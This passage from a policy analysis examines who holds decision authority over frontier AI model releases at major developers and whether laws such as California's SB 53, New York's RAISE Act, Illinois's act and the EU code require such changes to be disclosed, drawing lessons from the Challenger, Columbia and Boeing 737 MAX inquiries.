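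Meta's revision also gave the officers more to decide. Meta used to label its "critical" category "stop development" and its "high" category "do not release". The labels are now "develop with mitigations" and "deploy with mitigations". This is a smaller change than it sounds, because Meta had also told staff in the first version to look for safeguards that would reduce the risk. But a model in either category can now proceed once the safeguards are good enough, so more depends on who judges them. Meta also began asking whether a model could "substantially contribute to" a catastrophe scenario. Its main test had been whether the model would "uniquely enable" one, and the new test appears to cover more models. Together these changes could make Meta's releases safer or riskier, depending on how strictly the two officers judge safeguards.

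The same officers confirm amendments to the framework. Meta's board oversees compliance in general but has no stated role in releases or amendments. Employees may report violations anonymously, but every report ultimately goes to the company's internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the director, even if the report is about the Chief AI Officer. At Anthropic, a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must reach a member of the board.

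### How the frameworks score on governance

Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025). They worked at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, and adapted the criteria from practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The governance criteria cover decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency.

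Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic down to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The median for governance was 20%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. For governance that score was 75%, further above the median than in any other part of the assessment. One explanation they offer is that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while parts of AI risk analysis still need to be invented. Publishing who makes a company's decisions, for example, doesn't require better science.

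One criterion was whether a company has an executive dedicated to risk. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. The twelve companies appear to be the developers METR lists, so the other eight, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and xAI, scored zero. Seven of the twelve also scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto, and noted that phrases such as "as appropriate" left companies free to choose what to do at important moments.

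These scores measure what companies have put in writing. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies' practice may differ from their commitments, that they scored the presence of a commitment, not its quality, and that scoring involves judgement. A zero for a risk executive doesn't mean that nobody at the company can object. OpenAI had an advisory group and a board with the power to reverse decisions, neither of which is a risk executive.

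The scores are also a poor guide to changes in who decides. Two months after the study, Anthropic stopped promising to tell its board about deployment decisions before acting on them. It kept its Responsible Scaling Officer, so nothing in that change would have lowered its 75% on that criterion. Meta would probably score higher on governance now that it has named its decision-makers, even though they have more discretion than the old labels implied. An average can also hide a missing veto, because a company can make up the lost points with good reporting or a well-described audit.

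The table compares the latest published versions from the four developers whose revisions are easiest to trace. For Anthropic, RSO is the safety officer and LTBT is the outside trust. For OpenAI, SAG is the advisory group and SSC is the board committee.

| Developer and version | Capability determination | Safeguard sufficiency | Deployment decision | Power to amend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 | Chief executive and RSO approve the risk assessment; nobody named to declare the AI research threshold met | Chief executive and RSO; board and LTBT must also approve if marginal risk plays a "major role" | Chief executive and RSO settle plans that follow from a Risk Report; RSO approves other "relevant" decisions | Board, after consulting the LTBT |
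| OpenAI, 2 | SAG, though leadership may be able to overrule it | Leadership, on the SAG's recommendation | Chief executive or his designate; board can reverse; SSC can halt a release under the Delaware terms | Leadership, on the SAG's recommendation; board can reverse |
| Google DeepMind, 3.1 | "We" | "The appropriate governance function" | Nobody named; the same function must first accept the remaining risk | No approver named; "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates |
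| Meta, 2 | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Not assigned separately; part of the deployment decision | Chief AI Officer or director in one passage; Chief AI Officer's approval required in another | Chief AI Officer and director confirm |

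## What does experience in other high-risk industries show about moving safety authority?

AI safety frameworks are only about three years old, so there is little direct evidence of what happens after a company changes who decides. Spaceflight, aviation, banking and nuclear power have longer records, including official inquiries that questioned the decision-makers.

### How Thiokol's managers reversed their engineers

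The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, where rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold. The evening before, Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA against launching, then changed its advice the same night.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the reversal from testimony. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. On the coldest earlier flight, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and gas had blown past a seal. Thiokol's engineers in Utah concluded that the shuttle should not launch below 53°F. Robert Lund, the company's vice-president of engineering, presented that recommendation to NASA on a conference call.

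NASA's booster managers objected. George Hardy said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch. Somebody pointed out that gas had also blown past a seal on a flight at 75°F, and the engineers admitted they could not quantify the danger. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private, and the discussion lasted about thirty.

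Around ten engineers and four senior managers took part in the private discussion. Two of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager, said a management decision was necessary and asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". The four managers then decided without polling the engineers, and one of them, Joseph Kilminster, told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody spoke.

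NASA's written launch criteria set no temperature limit for the joint, so the decision depended on whose judgement counted. Thiokol changed that without amending any document. Kilminster had always signed the company's readiness papers, so managers already had the formal right to decide. The engineers had real authority only as long as the managers deferred to them. Even Boisjoly told the commission that managers were entitled to hear an engineer's view and then decide.

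The burden of proof also moved. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove that the boosters would fail. They couldn't, because the data were inconclusive, which under the usual burden would have been a reason to wait. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at the urging of Mulloy's NASA centre, against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer".

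The officials with the final say over the launch never heard about the argument. Mulloy spoke to the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, at about 11.30 that night, but only about the recovery ships and the weather at sea. He didn't mention the O-rings because he believed his own level of management was responsible for the issue and had resolved it. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. For six flights in a row, Mulloy had also waived a launch constraint arising from the O-ring problem. The two levels of management above his own had not known about the constraint or the waivers.

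The manager responsible for the boosters therefore also decided whether their problems were serious enough for his superiors to consider. Anthropic's "major role" test for marginal risk has a similar weakness.

### Columbia and the power to grant waivers

Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and shuttle managers had gradually stopped treating it as a danger to the crew.

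The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described a safety culture "straining to hold together the vestiges" of a once robust programme. Its investigators had expected to find a much stronger safety organisation than the one the Challenger commission criticised. The managers who had to meet the launch schedule also controlled the technical requirements and could waive them. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted by Warwick in FlightGlobal.

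The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended that NASA create an independent Technical Engineering Authority, responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them. According to the text reproduced by Spaceflight Now, only the authority could grant waivers. It would also verify launch readiness independently, get its money directly from NASA headquarters, and decide "what is and is not an anomalous event".

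That last power would have closed a gap that Aldrich described after Challenger. NASA had a system for logging anomalies and sending them up to his office. But the booster project had decided that O-ring erosion was not an anomaly, and that decision kept reports of it from reaching him for review through the system.

The board did not prescribe an organisational structure, and NASA tried more than one. It first put an Independent Technical Authority in the chief engineer's office, which took technical requirements out of the shuttle programme's direct control. According to a status report on SpaceRef, a task group that checked NASA's response thought this met the intent of the recommendation. In its implementation plan, NASA (2004) said it had also set up an engineering and safety centre to carry out its own tests and analysis. This meant a reviewer would not have to rely entirely on the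 programme's evidence.

In 2006 NASA moved technical authority again, to the engineering organisations at its field centres, with parallel authorities for safety and for health. Programme managers do not control these authorities' budgets, and the authorities can take a disagreement up to the Administrator, the head of NASA.

The Administrator can still overrule them. In June 2006 the chief engineer and the chief safety officer both declined to endorse the next shuttle launch because more foam might break off. Michael Griffin, the Administrator, went ahead, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight returned safely, which is weak evidence that he was right, since a launch with a one in fifty chance of disaster will usually succeed. But Griffin knew what the objections were when he overruled them, whereas the people who decided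 to launch Challenger had not heard that there were any.

### How Boeing came to certify its own work

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States, but it has long relied on manufacturers' employees to check much of the work. It used to appoint those employees individually, and they dealt directly with FAA engineers. Congress mandated a newer system, Organization Designation Authorization, which Boeing joined in 2009. Under this system, Boeing selected the employees and they reported to its own managers. Critics quoted by Good Morning America said this delegation created a conflict of interest.

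Delegation under the new system was close to a pure shift in authority. The airworthiness standards stayed the same, but the people who judged whether a design met them depended more on the company that wanted to sell the aircraft.

A congressional inquiry found that these employees had not always passed on what they knew. One of them raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not relay them to the FAA, and the design did not change enough as a result, according to Business Jet Traveler. Boeing also withheld a simulator result in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to this kind of failure. Federal guidelines assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds. The company had no legal duty to share the result, which the inquiry called "inconceivable and inexcusable".

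The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the problem was that the aircraft was "compliant and not safe". If so, a stricter decider might have certified it too, because the standards themselves allowed a bad assumption about pilots. But an FAA engineer who had seen the simulator result could have challenged that assumption, so it mattered that only Boeing's staff had seen it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) also blames "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". (The Democratic majority's staff wrote the inquiry's report.)

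Congress changed the arrangement in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The main changes to delegation were these:

- The FAA must approve each person a manufacturer selects to act on its behalf.
- It may not delegate findings about a critical design feature until it has itself reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will behave.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that act without a pilot's command.
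- Manufacturers may not stop these employees from talking to the FAA, and managers who interfere with their work face penalties.

Congress kept delegation because the FAA doesn't have enough engineers to do all the work itself. It took back one judgement that had gone wrong and gave the delegated employees some protection from their employer. In 2024, an expert panel required by the Act reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit in a way that reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and layoffs.

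### What the bank studies measured

Inquiries follow disasters, so they can't show how often a similar arrangement does no harm. Two studies of American banks before and during the 2007–2008 financial crisis cover both banks that did well and banks that did badly.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, asked whether it mattered who a bank's chief risk officer reported to. They collected data on 372 banks for 2006, but only 85, mostly larger ones, disclosed enough about reporting lines. They compared shareholders' returns from July 2007 to December 2008, allowing for differences in size, capital, lending and several other characteristics. The 85 banks lost an average of 26% of their share value.

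| Arrangement in 2006 | Banks | Difference in share return | Difference in return on equity, 2007–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk officer reports to the board | 7 | +24 percentage points | +9.5 percentage points |
| Risk officer reports to the chief executive | 6 | −28 percentage points | −17 percentage points |
| Risk officer sits on the executive board | 31 | −4 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero | +0.4 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero |

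The differences in the first two rows are very large, but they come from thirteen banks, so one or two unusual banks could have changed either figure a lot. The standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 41 points for the first share-return estimate. For the second, the interval runs from a loss of 55 points to almost no effect.

The same regressions suggest that a risk committee needs to meet often to be useful. Having a committee was associated with a return 31 points lower, but each yearly meeting was associated with a return about 5 points higher. The combined association therefore turned positive at between six and seven meetings a year. The average bank's committee met about four times.

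Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 bank holding companies that held 78% of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They built an index of how much importance each company gave its risk managers and how well its board oversaw risk. Their main outcome was the average loss on a company's shares over the worst 5% of trading days each year, which is closer to a measure of safety than an average return is.

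During the crisis, companies with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had smaller extreme losses, fewer bad loans and higher profits. Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each company with itself in other years from 1995 to 2010, and a higher index was still linked to smaller extreme losses. This makes it harder to attribute the link to permanent differences between companies, such as a cautious founding culture.

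Both results are correlations. A cautious bank may both give its risk officer access to the board and buy fewer dangerous mortgages, in which case changing the reporting line at a reckless bank might achieve little. Aebi and colleagues measured governance before the crisis, so the losses can't have caused the reporting lines, but they acknowledge that they had no valid statistical instrument to account for characteristics they couldn't observe.

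Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for the cautious-bank explanation. Companies that suffered extreme losses in the 1998 Russian crisis had weaker risk functions over the following decade, and did not strengthen them more than other companies did. A fixed attitude to risk could produce that pattern. A company might also become more cautious after heavy losses, and both tighten its controls and cut its risks. Comparing the same company over time would not rule that out. Further tests suggested that such changes in attitude couldn't explain the whole result, though Ellul and Yerramilli consider the explanations very difficult to separate.

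The outcomes measured are also financial, and a bank's shareholders lose money when its risks go wrong, while most of the people an AI model might harm own no shares in its developer. Aebi and colleagues add that independent risk officers may reduce a bank's returns in normal years, so a company that judged the arrangement during a boom might well drop it.

### Rules that treat a reorganisation as a safety change

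Some regulators review an organisational change before it takes effect, as they would a new valve or a new operating temperature.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation attaches a standard set of conditions to every nuclear site licence. Licence Condition 36, on organisational capability, requires the operator to have enough money and staff to run the site safely, and arrangements for controlling any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety. The condition followed a period of cuts and outsourcing in the industry. In 1998, for example, inspectors found that repeated reorganisation had weakened the management and technical base at Dounreay, a reactor research site in Scotland.

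Suppose a power station wants its commercial director to decide when a reactor restarts after a fault, a decision that has belonged to the head of nuclear safety. The condition would work roughly as follows:

1. The operator grades the change by its safety significance. The usual test is how much harm could result if someone had planned the change badly or carried it out badly, which prevents managers from giving a change a low grade merely because they expect it to go well.
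2. The operator documents why the change is safe. For a high grade, this normally includes independent review within the company.
3. Where its arrangements require it, the operator sends the documents to the regulator.
4. The regulator can order the operator to halt the change, and the operator then can't resume without the regulator's consent.

The change would need a grade even if the restart criteria stayed the same, because the condition applies to the structure itself. Most low-grade changes go through on the operator's own assessment, since approving every reorganisation would be slow and would leave the regulator partly responsible for running the company. The operator also does the initial grading, so a manager could understate a change, but the regulator can inspect the grading and insist on approving the arrangements behind it.

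The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has a process-safety standard for plants that handle large quantities of dangerous chemicals. It requires a "management of change" review before a plant alters its chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities. The review covers the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and who must authorise it. The standard doesn't list organisational changes among those that need a review.

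In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed fifteen people. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't make rules, recommended that OSHA amend its process safety standard to require a review of mergers, reorganisations, staffing changes and budget cuts. OSHA instead issued guidance to its inspectors in March 2009. It explained that the standard already requires a review of such changes if they may affect process safety at the plant, but not of head office changes that have no effect on the plant.

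OSHA's standard automatically requires a review of some changes in who decides. It requires a plant's written procedures to assign responsibility for emergency shutdown to qualified operators. A company that wanted operators to get the plant manager's permission first would have to change the procedure, and therefore review the change. But if it gave the plant manager a new boss with a production target, no procedure would change. Someone would have to argue that the new reporting line affected safety at the plant, and a manager who disagreed might never start a review. The British condition handles this case better because a change in structure is enough to trigger its process.

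The two regimes grew out of experience with accidents and inspections. There is no good comparison of accident rates with and without them, so the case for reviewing reorganisations rests mainly on how little effort it takes to ask about them and how badly some unreviewed ones have turned out.

### How far the comparison goes

A British nuclear operator needs a licence, and the regulator that grants it can stop a reorganisation. AI companies mostly amend their own frameworks, and although the first AI laws are in force, no regulator has a comparable general power to stop a change in who decides. A developer could copy Licence Condition 36's system for grading organisational changes, but its own staff would do the grading and its own executives could abandon the system.

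An outside regulator isn't always enough. Boeing's regulator had delegated much of the judgement back to the company. NASA's shuttle programme is in some ways a closer match for an AI developer, because NASA set and waived its own requirements and launched without needing a licence from anyone else. Its two major reforms of safety authority each came after a crew had died and outsiders had investigated.

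AI developers also have different evidence to work from than NASA did. NASA recovered its boosters after most flights, so engineers could see soot behind a seal and compare launches. An AI developer can count how often users break through its safeguards, but it may never learn whether a model it released helped someone prepare an attack. A mistaken judgement about a model could therefore go uncorrected for longer than one about a booster joint.

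Engineers also raise objections before launches that go well, but commissions don't investigate those launches, and some of the managers who overruled the engineers were probably right. An AI company therefore can't learn from accident records how often it should defer to its safety staff. Both shuttle inquiries do give strong reasons for making sure that the person who makes the final decision hears the staff's objections.

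## Must a developer disclose or justify a change in who decides?

A developer covered by California law probably has to publish and justify a change in who decides if its legally required framework names the previous decision-maker. If that framework names nobody, the company can give the decision to someone else without telling the public. New York and Illinois have copied California's rule on changes almost word for word, but neither version applied as of December 2026. The European Union's code of practice covers more kinds of change, but the details go to a regulator and may never become public.

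### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and review it at least once a year.

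The framework has to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects. One is reviewing risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company. Another is "instituting internal governance practices" so that staff carry out the rest. The law doesn't expressly require the company to say who makes the decision.

The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) reads SB 53 more strictly, as requiring a framework that "assigns governance and decision-making responsibilities". That is sensible advice for a client, since staff can't easily carry out a framework that doesn't say who is responsible for what. But *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that September, supports a looser reading. It describes the bill as setting no particular standards for these disclosures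 and requiring only that developers explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company that wrote "senior leaders review the safety evidence before each release" could reasonably claim to have described its approach.

Under SB 53, a company that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. A new decision-maker could therefore approve a model on the first day, and the public might not learn who approved it until four weeks later. The company doesn't have to publish the old text or a marked comparison. The law also sets no standard for the justification, so a single sentence might be enough.

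Only the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the law treats as large. Violations include failing to publish a required document and failing to comply with one's own framework. It is unclear whether a company that let the wrong person approve five models would have committed one violation or five. According to the committee's analysis, earlier versions of the bill had a maximum of $10 million and would have required independent audits from 2030.

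### Is a new decider a "material modification"?

SB 53 doesn't define the term, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted days after the governor signed the bill. Suppose a company's SB 53 framework includes the invented clause about the safety committee, and the company redrafts that clause as before, so that the chief executive decides after consulting the committee.

The company could argue that a change in who decides is immaterial because the thresholds and required safeguards have not changed. SB 53 also treats internal governance as a means of carrying out the other processes, so on this view a reorganisation matters only if those processes change too.

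The opposing argument seems better. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", and a rule about who must agree to a release is a central organisational protocol. Such a rule also directly describes how the company reviews safeguards when it decides to deploy, which is one of the ten required subjects. The legislature instructed courts to read SB 53 liberally in line with its purposes, which include transparency about how companies manage catastrophic risk. A court might also borrow from securities law, under which a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Replacing a strict decider with a lenient one can greatly increase the number of dangerous models released, and the people exposed to them would surely consider that important.

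Smaller edits are harder to classify as material or immaterial. A company might replace "the chief executive" with "the chief executive or a designate", or change a promise to inform the board "before deployment" to a promise to inform it "promptly". Its lawyers could call either edit a clarification. An immaterial change needs no justification, and the company itself first judges whether a change is material. Outsiders can dispute that judgement only if they notice the edit.

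Many other ways of moving authority don't modify the framework at all:

| Change | Does the text of the SB 53 framework change? | Must the company publish and justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive replaces the safety committee in the approval clause | Yes | Probably |
| The chief executive appoints more agreeable committee members | No | No |
| "The appropriate governance function" used to mean a research council and now means the vice-president for product launches | No | No |
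| The committee starts signing whatever the chief executive's staff draft | No | No, though the company may be breaching its framework if the committee no longer really decides |
| The company names a new decider in a separate voluntary policy | No | Unclear if the SB 53 framework relies on that policy; otherwise no |

SB 53 gives companies a reason to be vague about who decides. A company that names its decider has to justify a replacement and risks a penalty if somebody else makes the decision, but it can avoid most of this by referring only to "senior leadership".

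The rule against misleading statements partly makes up for that. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless it acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable. If a company told reporters that its safety committee approved every release when the chief executive alone approved them, it could be liable even if its framework didn't name a decision-maker. But a company that announces "we determined that the safeguards were sufficient" hasn't misled anyone about who decided.

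Staff can also report a breach. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law by the company. A safety researcher who saw the chief executive approve a model when the framework reserved that decision for the committee could go to the attorney general. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share its reports at least once a quarter with officers and directors, except any accused in a report. Directors therefore have a legal right to some information, but only if an employee complains first.

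Official clarification of "material modification" may take a while. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but only for the three terms that determine which models and companies the law covers. A court ruling is more likely to clarify the phrase. The attorney general's existing suit against OpenAI may show how much weight a court gives a company's internal policies, though it doesn't concern a change in who decides. No one could have enforced the equivalent rules in New York or Illinois yet.

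### More detail in New York, an auditor in Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and amendments aligning it with SB 53 in March 2026, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

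The amended RAISE Act has the same ten subjects and the same 30-day rule for material modifications, a term it also leaves undefined. However, a company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject. A company can describe its approach to release decisions without saying who makes them, but it would struggle to describe in detail how it handles them without disclosing this. A phrase like "the appropriate governance function" would look inadequate, although the Act doesn't explicitly require a company to identify the decider.

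New York will also require large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in its Department of Financial Services. The statement covers the company's addresses, its main owners and three contacts for the state, and the company must file again if any of this materially changes. A company may therefore have to report replacing one of these contacts but not replacing the person who approves its models. The office could close this gap, because it decides what else the statement must contain. It can also make rules to implement the Act, so it could define a material modification to include any change in who approves a release. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power.

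The maximum penalty in New York is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Carahsoft, a technology reseller, gives the same figures for Illinois. In both states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that both laws expressly rule out private lawsuits.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the Illinois governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when developers must have a disclosure statement on file and start reporting critical safety incidents. The duty to publish a framework begins on 1 January 2028 and includes California's list of subjects and its rule on material modifications.

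Annual independent audits begin on the same day or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer, whichever is later. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

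The report must include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for implementation. This is the closest any of the three state laws comes to addressing decision rights. "Empowerment" could cover real as well as formal authority. An auditor might ask whether the safety officer received test results in time to object, had enough staff to check them, and could delay a launch. An auditor who returned each year could also notice that a vice-president had taken over a council's work, even if the framework's text hadn't changed.

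The phrase "responsible for such implementation" clearly covers a safety officer who runs the framework, but may not cover a chief executive who approves releases. An auditor could also simply confirm that the company has appointed a senior officer, and no auditor can order a company to restore a committee's veto.

### Four kinds of responsibility in the EU code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under its timetable, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of these models in August 2026.

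The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to define who is responsible for systemic risks, its term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. It distinguishes four roles:

- *Oversight* means supervising the company's risk assessment and mitigation. A board committee or another independent body would normally do this.
- *Ownership* means managing the risks, and belongs to executives and the operational managers to whom they delegate.
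- *Support and monitoring* means helping with the risk process and checking it. A company is presumed to comply if, among other things, it gives this role to an executive who isn't also responsible for research or product development.
- *Assurance* means telling the board or an independent body whether the process is adequate, on the basis of internal or outside checks.

The separation in the third role addresses a problem investigators found in the shuttle programme, where managers responsible for the schedule could also waive technical requirements. But none of the four roles expressly includes the right to approve a release. A chief executive could own the risk and approve every model while a chief risk officer monitored the process and reported on it.

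A signatory must describe in its framework how it has allocated these responsibilities. Whenever it updates the framework, it must add a changelog explaining how and why, and give the Commission's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming the update. The changelog rule isn't limited to material changes, so a company that moved oversight from a board committee to an executive would need an entry even if it thought the change trivial. However, the public may see only a summary of the framework.

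### Whom do the compliance documents name?

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to meet both California and EU rules. It serves as the framework that SB 53 requires in California and as the public summary of a separate safety and security framework in the EU.

In the section on responsibility, OpenAI names companies and a board, but no individual. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the Code. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk "for EU purposes". They have no stated power to stop a release, though they would have strong reason to object if it might put their company in breach of EU rules.

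In its passages on accepting risk, OpenAI writes that a model "may be approved" if the remaining risk is acceptable, but it doesn't identify the approver. The company documents its reasons, drawing on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group. For more about deployment decisions, it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework, which gives the final say to the chief executive or someone he designates.

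If OpenAI rewrote the Preparedness Framework to give the final decision to the head of research but left the Frontier Governance Framework unchanged, it would have to publish and justify the change within 30 days if the appendix counts as part of the California framework. If the appendix is only background reading, the California framework would not have changed. The first interpretation is more convincing, because without the appendix OpenAI would barely have described how it reviews safeguards when deciding to deploy. OpenAI also writes that its two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices". But in its announcement, OpenAI (2026) presents the newer document as the one focused on specific regulatory obligations, so a lawyer could argue that the Preparedness Framework creates none.

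OpenAI's process for amending the Frontier Governance Framework works as follows:

1. The Safety Advisory Group, executive leadership or any of five named officers may propose an update. One of the five is the head of Preparedness, though it is disputed whether that team still exists.
2. The legal department oversees the process and determines which updates are necessary.
3. OpenAI presents material updates to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight".
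4. It publishes a changelog with its justifications for material updates within 30 days.

The third step gives directors more than they have under the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI promises to bring them material updates without being asked. It doesn't specify whether they see an update before it takes effect or can reject it. Nor does it specify who approves updates or decides which are material. The legal department is the likeliest to make that last judgement, and if it classed a new decider as a clarification, neither group of directors would have a stated right to see the change. (OpenAI's EU obligations would still require a changelog entry.)

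Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework dates from 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It covers compliance with SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and may differ from what the law requires. Anthropic's announcement lists the risks the new framework covers, its tiers for model capabilities, and its provisions on protecting model weights and responding to incidents, but doesn't mention who makes the decisions.

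Anthropic wrote that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly". That claim is fair for clear commitments in a compliance framework, but weaker for those in a voluntary policy. For example, Anthropic promised in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust about deployment decisions in advance. When it dropped that promise, almost certainly in February 2026, SB 53 required a justification only if the compliance framework contained or relied on the same promise. Anthropic's own rules still required its board to approve the revision.

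### What if the two documents name different people?

Suppose a company's voluntary policy requires the safety committee to approve each release, while its compliance framework leaves the decision to the chief executive. If she releases a model over the committee's objection, the company has still followed its compliance framework, so the state can't penalise it for breaking that framework. Breaking the voluntary policy carries no penalty of its own.

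The company could have followed both documents by releasing models only when the committee and the chief executive agreed. A voluntary policy can add a check in this way without conflicting with the legal one. But if the two deciders disagree and the company has to choose a document, it has a strong incentive to follow the one the state can enforce.

California's attorney general could make two arguments against the company. The first is that it misled the public, because its website still carried a policy requiring the committee's approval for releases. The rule against misleading statements covers statements about managing catastrophic risk in any document. The company might answer that it meant what it wrote when it published the policy. That defence would be much weaker if the company left the policy online after overruling the committee, and weaker still if it did the same with the next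 model.

The other argument is that the voluntary policy is part of the company's framework, since SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, not its title. This would be hard to sustain against Anthropic, which labels one document its compliance framework and the other voluntary. It would be easier against OpenAI, because its compliance document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for how the company makes deployment decisions.

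A company could prevent most of these disputes by stating in both documents which one prevails. That wouldn't fully settle who decides at OpenAI, because the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release under the terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, regardless of who has the decision under the two frameworks.

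## How should a reviewer ask whether decision authority has moved?

The law often lets a company change who decides without explaining why. The person most likely to notice such a change is therefore someone who compares the old and new frameworks, such as a director who has to approve the revision or a researcher who finds it on the company's website. Two published rubrics help a reviewer check who is in charge, but neither includes a test for whether that has changed.

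### What the existing rubrics cover

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, set out seven criteria for grading a framework from A to F, and 21 indicators to help graders apply them. They wrote it at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, when only four companies had published frameworks. Four of the indicators come close to the question of authority:

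- *Ownership*: is it clear who is responsible for implementing the framework?
- *Oversight*: are specific people responsible for overseeing the implementation, ideally not the same people who carry it out?
- *Autonomy*: do the people who implement the framework have enough independence, for example from the product team?
- *Revisions*: does the company keep reviewing the framework and update it where appropriate?

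In the invented clause, the chief executive replaces the safety committee as the judge of safeguards. Ownership is as clear as before, and perhaps clearer, because one named person has replaced a group. The company also gets credit under Revisions for having just updated its framework. A grader might notice the loss under Autonomy, because the chief executive is responsible for revenue. But that indicator concerns the people who implement the framework, and it isn't obvious that this includes a committee that approves releases.

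A grader who noticed that decision authority had moved might still not change the grade. Alaga and colleagues recommend grading the seven criteria rather than the 21 indicators, because grading every indicator would often take too long. Ownership and Oversight are two of the four indicators behind the single grade for compliance, so a change in one of them can easily leave that grade the same.

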